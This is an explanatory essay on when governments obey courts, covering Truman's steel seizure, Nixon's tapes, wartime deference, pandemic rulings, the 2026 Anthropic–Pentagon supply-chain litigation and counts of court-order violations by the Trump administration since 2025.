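Where courts are well established, most of their influence may come from plans that governments drop on legal advice, because government lawyers see far more plans than judges do. This influence is also very hard to measure, because ministers drop plans for many other reasons and may blame the lawyers when they abandon a plan they had already lost interest in. Some of the abandoned plans may have been lawful, in which case the government was too cautious. If a country's courts almost never rule against the government, the judges may be too frightened to do so, or the government may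 be so careful that they rarely need to.

### How researchers try to separate the two

*Compliance* (Kapiszewski and Taylor 2012) proposes one framework for measuring compliance and another for explaining it. Keeping the two separate makes sense because officials may do what a court ordered for reasons unrelated to the order.

Compliance is difficult even to measure. In the Maryland deportation case, a researcher who checked on E.L.A. between his two deportations would have found him back in the United States. The researcher would also have to decide whether to count the settlement as one broken order or as dozens of wrongful deportations. Even careful records of how officials responded to court orders leave out the orders that judges were afraid to give.

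*A Global Measure of Judicial Independence, 1948–2012* (Linzer and Staton 2015) scores whole judiciaries instead of individual orders. It counts judges as independent only if they decide without outside pressure and can expect the government to carry out their decisions. Linzer and Staton doubt that anyone can measure freedom from pressure on its own, because judges who expect defiance may change their rulings.

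Nobody can observe judicial independence directly, so Linzer and Staton combine eight indicators covering 200 countries. Most are ratings by researchers or other experts. One is the share of a country's money held in banks, on the theory that people trust banks more when courts protect property. A statistical model estimates how well each indicator distinguishes independent courts from dependent ones and weights the better ones more heavily. One indicator rated Cuba highly because it also measured public order, and the model gave it little weight.

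These scores can reflect changes that a compliance rate might miss. Argentina's score rose in the early 1980s and fell at the end of the decade, when the president began packing the Supreme Court. But the most influential indicator measures limits on the executive in general, so a strong legislature could raise a country's score even if its judges were timid. The experts may also be influenced by how often a government obeys its courts, which would bring back the selection effect.

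Fjelstul and Carrubba (2018), in *The Politics of International Oversight*, study disputes before they reach a court, using more than 13,000 cases that the European Commission opened against member states between 2003 and 2013. When one of these disputes ends early, the government may have corrected an honest mistake or given up a deliberate violation, or the Commission may have dropped the case. Fjelstul and Carrubba modelled the negotiations to distinguish between these possibilities.

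The results suggest that deliberate violations are more common than accidental ones, which contradicts the view that states mostly break rules by mistake. The Commission can correct some deliberate violations, but it drops cases it thinks it is unlikely to win. These conclusions depend on the model, because governments rarely admit to breaking the law on purpose. The data also begin when the Commission opens a case, so they leave out violations it never pursued and unlawful plans governments had already abandoned.

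## Why did Truman and Nixon obey rulings that hurt them?

Obedience is most informative when a president loses something he badly wanted to keep. In 1952 the US Supreme Court ruled that Harry Truman could not keep the steel mills he had seized during the Korean War. In 1974 it ordered Richard Nixon to hand over tapes that he knew could end his presidency. Both men agreed within hours to obey.

### The steel mills

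In April 1952 American steelworkers were about to strike over pay. Their union had already postponed it for 99 days at the government's request. On April 8, hours before the deadline, Truman ordered Charles Sawyer, the Secretary of Commerce, to take over the mills. In his *Radio and Television Address to the American People* (1952), Truman warned that the country had no stockpile of the steel it needed for defence, so a strike would stop the supply of shells and bombs to Korea.

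Truman had a lawful alternative to seizing the steel mills, because the Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 let a president seek a court order delaying a strike for 80 days. But Congress had passed the act over his veto and many people thought it was anti-labour, as Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* explains. He relied on his constitutional powers instead. According to the ABA Journal's *April 8, 1952*, government lawyers told an astonished trial judge, David Pine, that a president has unlimited power in a national crisis and can decide what counts as one. Pine ruled against the seizure on April 29, and the government kept the mills only because higher courts paused his order.

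Truman had little support. Gallup (2004) reports that his approval rating had fallen to a record low of 22% in February. Milestone Documents' *Youngstown Sheet and Tube Co. v. Sawyer* describes editorials accusing him of dictatorship and members of Congress calling for his impeachment. Senators also proposed to stop him spending public money on running the mills. But Congress as a whole did nothing to end the seizure in the eight weeks it lasted.

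The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by 6 to 3 on June 2, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Roosevelt or Truman had appointed all nine justices, and two of Truman's four appointees voted against him. This made it hard to dismiss the ruling as the work of political enemies.

### Jackson's three categories

Justice Hugo Black's opinion for the Court held that neither a statute nor the constitution gave Truman the power to seize the mills. Lawyers now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who agreed with the result but thought a president's powers depended on what Congress had done. Jackson described three situations:

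- **Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its greatest, because it includes everything Congress can delegate as well as the president's own powers.
- **Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it.** The president is in a "zone of twilight", where it may be unclear which branch has the power, and the answer may depend on events.
- **The act conflicts with what Congress has decided, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its weakest. The president can win only if the constitution puts the matter beyond Congress's control.

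Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had set out other ways to handle such disputes and Truman had not followed them. The Robert H. Jackson Center's *The Three-Part Framework, Jackson's Youngstown Opinion* quotes his warning that judges should be cautious about accepting a presidential power "at once so conclusive and preclusive".

The categories also help predict how dangerous defiance would be. A president who loses a case in the last category has already gone against Congress, and would have to defy the courts as well to continue.

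### What Truman could have done

Truman had promised to obey before he knew the result. Asked on May 1 whether he would accept the Court's decision, he replied "Of course I would", and added that he had no ambition to be a dictator, according to the Truman Library (1952). Three weeks later he told a news conference that nobody could take the power of seizure away from a president, but also that he would return the mills if he lost. His press secretary explained afterwards that he did not expect to lose, so he probably thought the promise would not require him to give up much.

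Truman ordered Sawyer to give up the mills as soon as the ruling came, and the steelworkers went on strike the same day. In his *Special Message to the Congress on the Steel Strike* (1952), Truman asked for a law allowing him to take the mills back. The Senate rejected the idea by 47 to 32 and asked him to use Taft–Hartley instead. He never did, and the strike lasted 53 days.

The message to Congress also shows that obeying the ruling was less damaging than Truman had suggested in April. The companies and the union had offered to keep making steel for the most urgent military needs, and he thought this would cover those needs, though not the rest of the defence programme. Reporters had also pointed him to a section of the Selective Service Act that let the government seize plants whose owners refused its orders for steel. Because he could still get some steel lawfully, defying the ruling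 was less tempting.

Defiance would also have been hard to carry out. Sawyer had asked the companies' presidents to manage the mills for the government, so Truman would have needed them to keep working for him after they had beaten him in court. Soldiers could have occupied the mills but couldn't have run them. Sawyer also had good reason to be careful, because an appeals court had nearly jailed him for contempt in 1951.

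*Youngstown* is therefore good evidence that presidents obey because they need other people's cooperation, but weaker evidence that they obey because they fear the voters. Truman had announced in March that he would not run again, so voters could punish only his party. He may also simply have believed that presidents should obey the Supreme Court. His own statements are hardly neutral evidence of this, but nobody seems to have had to persuade him to comply.

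### The Saturday Night Massacre

Nixon took much more persuading. In June 1972 burglars connected to his re-election campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. A year later a former aide revealed that Nixon secretly recorded his conversations. Archibald Cox, a special prosecutor investigating the burglary and the attempted cover-up, demanded some of the tapes. Nixon refused, citing executive privilege, a president's right to keep discussions with advisers confidential.

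A White House press officer said that Nixon would obey a "definitive" decision of the Supreme Court. The promise was vague because Nixon could decide for himself what counted as definitive. It also did not cover lower courts, such as the appeals court that in October 1973 upheld an order to surrender the tapes.

Nixon offered edited summaries and told Cox to stop asking for recordings. Cox refused. On Saturday, October 20, Nixon ordered the Attorney General, Elliot Richardson, to fire Cox. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would protect the prosecutor's independence, and he resigned instead. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his post. Robert Bork, next in line, then fired Cox.

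Nixon needed only one willing official, and he got the dismissal he wanted that same evening, so this "Saturday Night Massacre" does not prove that officials can stop a president, though people often cite it as proof. The refusals mattered because the public could see from them that something was badly wrong. Gallup happened to be polling that weekend, and its *More Said 'Fire Nixon' After Nixon Fired Cox* reports that support for forcing Nixon from office was about 30% among people interviewed before the firing and 45% among those interviewed afterwards.

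Nixon gave in to the appeals court within days. Time's *The United States v. Richard M. Nixon, President, et al* (1974) quotes his lawyer assuring the trial judge, John Sirica, that "This President does not defy the law". The White House then reported that two of the nine tapes did not exist and that a third had a gap of 18½ minutes. Nixon also had to accept a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, whom he could not fire without the approval of congressional leaders.

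Richardson and Ruckelshaus could not prevent the firing, but they helped make it too politically damaging for Nixon. This suggests that officials and the public constrain presidents together. A president can easily replace an official who resigns quietly, but when several resign over a dispute that voters are following, they can help the public coordinate against the president, as a court ruling does in the coordination account.

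### The eight hours

Jaworski demanded recordings of 64 more conversations, and this time the case reached the Supreme Court. At the hearing on July 8, 1974, Justice Thurgood Marshall pressed Nixon's lawyer, James St. Clair, on whether the President was leaving the question to the Court. St. Clair said he was submitting it for the Court's "guidance and judgment", but that the President had obligations of his own. Time noted that the justices never directly asked whether Nixon would comply.

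The justices ruled against Nixon on July 24, in *United States v. Nixon*. They recognised executive privilege but held that a general wish for confidentiality could not justify withholding evidence needed for a criminal trial. All eight justices who took part agreed. Nixon had appointed three of them, including Chief Justice Warren Burger, who wrote the opinion. This left Nixon little basis for calling the decision less than definitive. *Nixon, United States v. 418 U.S. 683 (1974)*, an encyclopedia entry, mentions reports that the unanimity was an important reason he complied.

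Nixon was at his house in California, and eight hours passed before St. Clair announced that Nixon would obey. The White House said at the time that Nixon and his aides had discussed only how to announce it. White House officials later gave The New Republic a different account. They said one long-time adviser had suggested that Nixon declare he was defying the Court to protect the presidency, publicly destroy the remaining tapes, and then resign. Nixon rejected the idea.

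Meanwhile the White House lawyer Fred Buzhardt was listening to recordings from June 23, 1972, in which Nixon approved a plan to use the CIA to obstruct the Watergate investigation. Buzhardt reported that they would finish Nixon politically but not necessarily destroy his legal defence. Nixon had this advice before St. Clair made the announcement, so he did not obey out of a belief that the tapes were harmless.

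The New Republic's account includes no plan for defying the Court and staying in office. Even the adviser's plan for defiance ended with Nixon resigning. Vice President Gerald Ford had been saying that impeachment was becoming less likely, but he conceded that defiance would create "a whole new ball game", according to Time. The House Judiciary Committee was about to vote on impeachment, and on July 27 six of its 17 Republicans joined the Democrats in approving the first charge. Defiance would have given the other 11 a new and simple reason to abandon Nixon.

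Nixon could have tried evasion instead. St. Clair had already suggested that preparing the tapes might take two months, and the White House could again have reported that some were missing. But Nixon's lawyers had become much less useful for evasion. When St. Clair read the June 23 transcripts, he concluded that Nixon must release them promptly, according to Time's *The Last Week*. St. Clair expected the transcripts to come out anyway and feared that this could ruin both him and the President. He showed them to Charles Wiggins, one of Nixon's defenders in the House, who said Nixon could either disclose them or plead the right not to incriminate himself.

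Nixon published the transcripts on August 5. Two days later, senior Republicans Barry Goldwater, Hugh Scott and John Rhodes told him his position in Congress was hopeless. He announced his resignation on August 8.

The polls moved more slowly than this account might suggest. The table combines Gallup's figures with those in *How the Watergate crisis eroded public support for Richard Nixon* (Kohut, 2014).

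| Date | Event | Wanted Nixon out of office |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 1973 | Televised Senate hearings | 26% |
| October 19–20, 1973 | Just before Cox's firing | About 30% |
| October 21–22, 1973 | Just after Cox's firing | 45% |
| Late October 1973 | Nixon agrees to release tapes | 28% |
| Early November 1973 | Dispute continues | 38% |
| June 1974 | Supreme Court case pending | 44% |
| Early August 1974 | After the ruling and the committee's votes | 57% |

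Gallup changed its question in 1974, so the last two figures aren't strictly comparable with the others. The drop in late October 1973 still suggests that Nixon could recover some support by giving in, but by then voters had also seen him hold a press conference and achieve a diplomatic success with Russia.

The effect of the Supreme Court's ruling on public opinion is harder to determine. Only 24% of Americans approved of Nixon in his last weeks, but his rating had already been as low as 31% a year earlier. Kohut connects the final rise in support for removal with the ruling and the committee's recommendation, while Gallup connects it with the June 23 tape. According to YouGov, about half of Republicans still approved of Nixon shortly before he resigned. His immediate problem was Congress, where he needed the support of just over a third of the Senate to avoid removal. This fits the coordination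 account well, because Republican legislators had been reluctant to abandon him one at a time, and open defiance of the ruling would have given them an obvious moment to do it together.

The ruling also offered Nixon recognition of executive privilege. He stressed this in his statement accepting the decision and said he hoped complying would strengthen the privilege for later presidents. His reasoning resembles the bargain in insurance theory, but he had few other ways to present a unanimous defeat as an achievement.

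### The speech Roosevelt never gave

Franklin Roosevelt was in a much stronger position in early 1935. His party had gained seats in the midterm elections and held more than two-thirds of the seats in each house of Congress.

Many American bonds and private contracts contained a gold clause, which entitled the lender to repayment in gold or its equivalent. Roosevelt had raised the official price of gold from $20.67 to $35 an ounce, so a $1 debt under such a clause would now cost the borrower $1.69. Congress cancelled the clauses, and lenders sued. Leuchtenburg (1966), in *The Origins of Franklin D. Roosevelt's "Court-Packing" Plan*, estimates that the country's debt would have increased by nearly $70 billion if the government had lost.

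Roosevelt met Treasury officials on January 10, while the Court was hearing the cases, and said that he could not accept an adverse decision. One of the officials was Robert Jackson, who later wrote an opinion in *Youngstown*. Jackson recorded that "Outright defiance of the Court was possible", according to The Jackson List's *White House Discussion of the Possibility of Losing in the Supreme Court* (2025). They also discussed adding justices to the Court.

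By February Roosevelt had prepared an emergency proclamation that would have imposed a 90-day ban on paying debts at the higher rate, and a message asking Congress to prevent bondholders from suing for the extra money. *Compelled to look beyond* (Rauchway, 2024) reports that in a draft radio address he quoted Lincoln's argument against judicial supremacy and said that he was "compelled to look beyond the letter of the law to the spirit". The proposed law would have been evasion, but the proclamation and the speech came much closer to open defiance.

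Defying this ruling would have been easier than keeping the steel mills. The government could have refused to pay its bondholders, who had no way to seize money from the Treasury. Private debts would have been harder to control, because judges could have kept ordering borrowers to pay.

On February 18 the Court ruled for the government by 5 to 4. It held that Congress could constitutionally cancel gold clauses in private contracts but not in government bonds. It also held that the bondholders could recover nothing because they had suffered no loss. As in *Marbury*, the Court gave the government no order to disobey. Roosevelt joked to a colleague that the nation had missed a "marvelous radio address". In June he still asked Congress to block further claims, and it did.

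Vladeck writes in *178. The Gold Clause Cases* that scholars agree the Court backed down but disagree about why. The justices may have heard about Roosevelt's plans. They may also have agreed that the economy could not bear the cost, since the same five justices had upheld emergency relief for Minnesota mortgage borrowers a year earlier. Vladeck emphasises that Congress had passed the laws, so the Court faced both other branches. In the terms Jackson later used, Roosevelt's power was at its greatest, while Truman's was at its weakest.

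### Soldiers at Little Rock

Dwight Eisenhower's case is different because the court order was not directed at him. In September 1957 Governor Orval Faubus of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of Central High School in Little Rock, which was under a federal court order to desegregate. Eisenhower met Faubus and tried to persuade him to give way. Faubus withdrew the Guard after a federal judge ordered him to stop interfering, but a mob gathered at the school and the students had to leave. On September 24 Eisenhower took control of the Arkansas Guard and sent about a thousand soldiers from the 101st Airborne Division to protect the students.

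Eisenhower had never publicly endorsed *Brown*, and he told the country that personal opinions about the decision had no bearing on enforcing it. He seems to have been defending federal authority more than desegregation. A president who let a governor use troops to block a federal court order would have had trouble enforcing any other federal law that state officials opposed.

The next year the Little Rock school board asked to postpone desegregation for two and a half years because of the hostility. In *Cooper v. Aaron*, the Supreme Court refused and declared that its interpretation of the Constitution bound state officials. All nine justices signed the opinion individually to emphasise their agreement. The Court could make this claim much more confidently after a president had sent soldiers to enforce a desegregation order.

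Soldiers could escort students into a school but could not make the state keep it open. Faubus closed the city's high schools for the whole of the next school year. They reopened in August 1959, after federal judges had struck down the closure law and local voters had removed three segregationists from the school board.

### Would a stronger president have obeyed?

Truman and Nixon were both very unpopular, and neither could count on Congress. A popular president with a loyal party might not behave the same way. Judges may also be more willing to rule against a president who is already weak, so strong presidents may be underrepresented among those who lost. Roosevelt was by far the strongest of the three presidents who faced a possible defeat, and he was the one who prepared to resist and then won.

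Time wrote in 1974 that no president had ever explicitly defied a direct order of the Supreme Court acting as a body. That wording excludes Lincoln's dispute with a single justice in 1861. This record of compliance includes popular presidents, but the selection effect distorts it too.

Still, weakness doesn't explain everything that Truman and Nixon did. Truman promised to obey a month before the decision, when he still expected to win. Nixon's low rating did not stop him from firing Cox or from withholding the tapes for another nine months. But in July 1974 he faced a unanimous order from the country's highest court and had no further appeal. Roosevelt, too, planned to justify himself to the public and get Congress's help rather than simply ignore the Court, which suggests that even a very popular president expected defiance to hurt him politically. The 2026 tariff ruling is a better test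 of how much that harm matters to a president whose party is firmly behind him.

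## Do courts restrain governments in war and emergency?

Truman lost the steel case while American soldiers were fighting in Korea. That fits poorly with the usual account, in which judges defer to the government during a war or emergency, accepting its judgment in place of their own, and become bolder once the danger has passed. Like other kinds of judicial caution, deference can inflate compliance rates.

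### How judges defer

Judges can refuse to hear a case. Under the political question doctrine, US courts decline to decide a dispute if they think the constitution assigns it to Congress or the president, or if they have no legal standard for deciding it. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that President Bill Clinton linked to Osama bin Laden. The owner denied the link and sued, but a federal appeals court held in 2010 that judges could not review the decision to attack.

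Anyone who sues must also have standing, which requires a concrete injury that the government caused and that a court could put right. Standing is hard to prove if the government's programme is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law on the surveillance of foreigners abroad. They couldn't show that officials had intercepted their calls, because the government would not say whose calls it intercepted. The Supreme Court dismissed the case by 5 to 4.

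If a case goes ahead, the government can still withhold evidence as a state secret. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians who had died in a bomber crash asked for the air force's accident report. The air force objected that the plane had been testing secret equipment, and the Supreme Court accepted this without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and contained almost nothing about the equipment.

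Judges can also hear a case in full but accept the government's account of the facts without checking it. This kind of deference is the hardest to notice because the court seems to have reviewed the government's decision.

### The Civil War and the Second World War

In May 1861 Union soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland militia officer, for helping to destroy railway bridges. Chief Justice Roger Taney issued a writ of habeas corpus, an order to bring a prisoner before a judge and justify the detention. The general holding Merryman refused to comply because Lincoln had authorised the army to suspend habeas corpus. Taney sent a marshal to arrest the general, but guards turned the marshal away. Taney then wrote an opinion that only Congress could suspend the writ, and had it sent to Lincoln. Lincoln did not change his policy, and the army held Merryman until July. In 1863 Congress authorised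 the suspensions.

Lambdin Milligan went free because the Supreme Court did not decide his case until a year after the Civil War ended. In 1864 a military commission in Indiana had sentenced him to death for conspiring against the Union. In April 1866 the Court ordered his release and held that the military could not try civilians where the ordinary courts were open. By then the government had little reason to resist. The ruling did not help the many civilians the army had already tried.

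In June 1942 German submarines landed eight saboteurs on the American coast. President Franklin Roosevelt ordered a secret military trial and, according to his attorney general, Francis Biddle, said he would not hand the men over to any marshal who came with a writ. The Supreme Court justices reportedly heard that he intended to execute the men whatever they decided. They held a special summer hearing and, the day after it ended, upheld the trial. The government had executed six of the men by August 8, but the Court did not publish its reasons in *Ex parte Quirin* until October. This is about as clear a case as we are likely to find of a court yielding because it expected to be disobeyed, although the justices may also have thought the trial was lawful.

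In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld Fred Korematsu's conviction for staying on the Pacific coast after the army ordered people of Japanese ancestry to leave. The army had removed about 120,000 people, most of them US citizens. The Court relied on the army's judgment that it could not quickly separate disloyal residents from loyal ones. Government lawyers knew that other agencies disputed some of the army's claims of espionage, but did not make this clear to the justices. A federal judge vacated the conviction 40 years later.

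On the same day, in *Ex parte Endo*, the Court held that the government could not keep detaining a citizen it admitted was loyal. The justices reasoned that neither Congress nor the president had authorised such detention, which let them avoid the constitutional question. The government had announced the day before that it would let most of the detainees return to the coast, so the ruling forced little change in its policy. By then many detainees had spent more than two years in camps.

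### Guantánamo and Belmarsh

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US courts intervened while the conflict was still going on. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the government could detain an American captured in Afghanistan, but had to give him a fair chance to dispute the factual basis for his detention before a neutral decision-maker. Yaser Hamdi never got that hearing. The government sent him to Saudi Arabia a few months later, on condition that he give up his citizenship.

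The Court also ruled in 2004 that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could petition for habeas corpus. In *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), it stopped President George W. Bush's military trials because they did not follow the laws Congress had passed. Congress responded by authorising new military trials and removing the courts' power to hear the prisoners' habeas petitions. In *Boumediene v. Bush* (2008), the Court held by 5 to 4 that removing this power was unconstitutional.

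Because of the ruling, a judge reviewed the evidence against Lakhdar Boumediene and ordered his release that November. He left for France in 2009, after more than seven years in detention. Other prisoners won too, but the appeals court later made it easier for the government to justify detention, and victories became rare. The government had released most of the prisoners before *Boumediene*. Earlier rulings probably encouraged some of those releases, but diplomatic pressure did too.

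British judges have changed even more. During the Second World War, a regulation let the Home Secretary detain anyone he had "reasonable cause" to believe had hostile associations. In *Liversidge v. Anderson*, decided in November 1941, the House of Lords held that the minister only had to think he had reasonable cause and did not have to explain his reasons to a court. Lord Atkin, the only dissenter, complained that his colleagues were "more executive minded than the executive". British courts later preferred his view.

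In December 2004 Britain's Law Lords ruled by 8 to 1 against a law that let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. Several of the suspects were in Belmarsh prison. Most of the judges accepted the government's claim that there was an emergency. But the government was not detaining British suspects who posed a similar threat, so the judges doubted that it needed to detain the foreigners. They could see this inconsistency without second-guessing any secret intelligence.

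British courts can't strike down an act of Parliament, so the Lords could only declare that the law was incompatible with human rights, which put the government under no legal duty to change it. The detainees stayed in custody for about three more months, until Parliament replaced detention with "control orders", which restricted where suspects could go and whom they could meet.

### What the numbers show

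Famous cases can support either view of wartime courts, depending on which ones we pick. Epstein, Ho and colleagues (2005), in *The Supreme Court During Crisis*, tried to avoid this problem by examining every Supreme Court decision on civil rights and liberties from the 1941 to the 2001 terms. Their summary, *The Effect of War on the Supreme Court*, reports 3,344 such decisions, 23% of them made during a war.

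The study matched wartime cases with similar peacetime ones, taking account of the justices' ideology, the year, the importance of the case and how the lower court had ruled, and compared how often the person claiming a right won. For cases that arose from a war, it separately compared those the Court decided during the war with those it decided afterwards. The ranges in the table are 95% intervals calculated from the study's standard errors.

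| Cases | Method | Number | Effect of war on the claimant's chance of winning | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to a war | Matched | 814 | −10 points | −16 to −4 |
| Unrelated to a war | Regression | 3,210 | −7 points | −13 to −1 |
| Arising from a war | Matched | 62 | −1 point | −25 to +23 |
| Arising from a war | Regression | 134 | +9 points | −9 to +27 |

Claimants won about half of all cases, so a wartime fall of ten percentage points in their success rate is substantial. The fall was 13 points in cases about free speech and other First Amendment rights, and eight points in criminal procedure cases. It was most consistent during the Second World War and small during the Vietnam War, and it did not seem to last into peacetime.

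The result for war cases was surprising because almost all earlier scholars had expected the effect to be strongest there. Epstein and colleagues suggest that in these cases the justices stop weighing liberty against security and ask whether Congress authorised the president's actions. They note that the justices' ideology, normally a good predictor of their votes, did little to predict the outcome of war cases.

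The ranges for war cases in this table are wide, though. The matched estimate is compatible with no effect, but also with a fall twice as large as the one in ordinary cases. The regression makes a large fall less likely. Even a true effect of zero would not show that the Court protected rights in wartime, because the justices could have deferred just as much after a war.

Howell and Ahmed (2012), in *Voting For The President*, studied cases from 1933 to 2007 in which the federal government was a party, and focused on those that most directly involved the president. Supreme Court justices were about eight percentage points more likely to side with the president during major wars. The difference was 15 points in cases about the meaning of statutes and zero in constitutional cases. This makes sense if justices want to help a wartime president without permanently enlarging the office, since Congress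 can rewrite a statute later. But the justices may also hear different cases in wartime, or postpone the most difficult ones until the war is over. Howell and Ahmed also cite a study by Tom Clark, which found that appeals court judges were more likely to rule against the government during wars.

### Should judges defer?

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that judges should defer heavily to the government in emergencies. Officials have secret information that judges lack, and they can act within hours, while courts work slowly. A judge who wrongly blocks a security measure could also do enormous harm. Posner and Vermeule accept that governments make mistakes but think judges are unlikely to improve on their decisions.

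Whether judicial review of security measures does more good than harm depends on how many of the measures are needless and how often judges err. Suppose, hypothetically, that a government takes 100 measures, and that in normal times judges strike down 80% of the needless ones and, by mistake, 10% of the necessary ones. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, review does more good than harm when more than 11 of the measures are needless. In an emergency, judges have worse information, so suppose they strike down only 50% of the needless measures and 30% of the necessary ones. Review then does more good than harm only if more than 37 measures are needless. The threshold is higher still if blocking a necessary measure is more harmful than allowing a needless one.

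Critics reply that frightened governments take many more needless measures, especially against unpopular minorities. In Weingast's terms, the majority has little reason to resist an abuse that falls on somebody else. Posner and Vermeule answer that judges share the public's fears and are unlikely to protect minorities either. *Korematsu* supports both sides, because the government needlessly forced Japanese Americans from their homes on the West Coast and the Supreme Court upheld the policy.

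Judges' lack of information is a weaker reason to defer than it seems, because the government often controls how much they know. The judges in *Reynolds* could have read the accident report in private, and the government's lawyers in *Korematsu* could have told the court about the disputed evidence. The need for speed justifies deference in the first days of a crisis, but hardly does so when a prisoner has been waiting for six years.

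According to Howell and Ahmed, Posner and Vermeule also call judicial deference in wartime "inevitable" and expect courts to take back their power when peace returns. The evidence supports the claim that courts tend to defer, but *Youngstown* and *Boumediene* are hard to reconcile with the claim that deference is inevitable.

### Courts in the pandemic

Most of this debate is about war and terrorism, but *The Bound Executive* (Ginsburg and Versteeg, 2020) surveys how more than 100 countries responded to COVID-19. It finds that courts, legislatures and local governments often constrained national leaders. Courts checked whether governments had followed the proper procedure for using emergency powers, and weighed restrictions on rights against public health. Some also ordered governments to do more against the virus. *COVID-19 and the Bound Executive*, Ginsburg and Versteeg's summary of their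 early findings, adds that courts supervised decisions to postpone elections.

Kosovo's constitutional court ruled in March 2020 that the government had restricted movement without legal authority. In April, a judge in Malawi suspended a lockdown after campaigners complained that it did not provide for the poor. But that month President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador openly refused to follow rulings against detaining people who broke quarantine.

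Ginsburg and Versteeg think executives are easier to constrain in a pandemic than in a security crisis, because a pandemic moves more slowly, information is spread around the country, and national leaders need local governments to carry out their policies. Posner and Vermeule's argument could therefore hold for terrorist attacks but not for pandemics.

The survey covers the first months of the pandemic, and a count of countries where judges intervened doesn't measure how much governments gave up. Other research is less encouraging. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) found in *This time is different* that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the media. *Executive overreach and underreach in the pandemic* argues that emergencies let leaders consolidate power when courts and parliaments are least eager to take responsibility.

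### Troops in Chicago

In October 2025 President Donald Trump took control of several hundred National Guard troops and sent them to the Chicago area, saying that protesters were preventing immigration officers from enforcing the law. Illinois sued. The trial judge, April Perry, compared the administration's account of the violence with other evidence, found the account unreliable, and blocked the deployment.

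On December 23, in *Trump v. Illinois*, the Supreme Court refused to lift the block, with three justices dissenting. The statute lets a president call up the Guard when he cannot enforce federal law with "the regular forces". The majority thought this probably meant the regular military, so Trump first had to identify a legal power to use soldiers to enforce the law in Illinois, and he had not done so. As in *Endo*, the justices relied on what Congress had authorised and did not have to decide how dangerous the situation was. In the same term, the Court ruled against Trump's tariffs (Sherman and Whitehurst, 2026, *Takeaways from Supreme Court term*).

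A week later Trump announced he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland, though he said troops might return. The ruling was interim and decided only whether the deployment could go ahead while the case continued. It also left open whether he could use the Insurrection Act, which gives presidents a separate power to deploy soldiers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Two courts disagreed in 2026 about how far to trust the government's account of a security risk. Anthropic would not let the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) use its AI model, Claude, for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes, so it had to bring two cases.

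The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the challenge under a 2018 law on government purchasing. In April it refused to suspend the designation because it was reluctant to manage how the department obtained AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that two judges suggested at the hearing in May that Claude's unpredictability and the government's distrust of its supplier were enough to justify the designation. The same two judges upheld it on September 25, holding that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of Hegseth's job. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

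Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California had already ruled for Anthropic on the other designation on August 27, in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She agreed that the government deserved deference on national security, but looked closely at its evidence. The government's whole rationale was in a four-page memorandum, and it had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after the department installed it. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

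Lin found that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the statute and that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for criticising it. Like the British judges in the Belmarsh case, she relied partly on the government's inconsistency. Just before calling Anthropic a threat, Hegseth had proposed using a law that would have treated it as essential to national security, and the department was still trying to agree on a contract with the company just afterwards.

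Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the department could do, but it is a weaker reason for the government's attempt to stop defence contractors from dealing with Anthropic even on non-military work.

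The two statutes differ, so both rulings could be legally correct. But both courts asked what Congress had authorised and reached opposite conclusions, largely because they demanded different amounts of evidence. Judges who ask what Congress intended still have to decide how far to trust the executive.

The designation that the Washington court had upheld stayed in place after Anthropic won in California. On October 13 Anthropic asked the Washington court's full bench to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). By November 20 the court had not decided whether to rehear it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured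 the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's earlier, preliminary order, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026).

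## Has the US executive obeyed the federal courts since January 2025?

Since January 2025, Donald Trump's second administration has obeyed most of the court orders against it, but judges have found that it violated far more orders than other recent administrations did. Most of the violated orders came from trial courts. The administration has never told the Supreme Court that it would defy a ruling, but when it loses there, it often looks for another way to get the result it wanted.

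### Counting the violations

Thanawala (2026), in *Trump flouts lower court rulings in unprecedented display of executive power*, reviewed hundreds of pages of court records for the Associated Press. In the administration's first 15 months, trial judges ruled that it was violating an order in at least 31 lawsuits, about one in eight of those in which a court had at least temporarily blocked its actions. The 31 lawsuits concerned matters such as mass layoffs, foreign aid and disaster relief, and officials eventually backed down in about a third of them. Legal scholars and former judges could recall at most a few violations in the full term of any other recent administration. Democratic presidents had appointed 22 of the judges who found violations, and Republican presidents seven.

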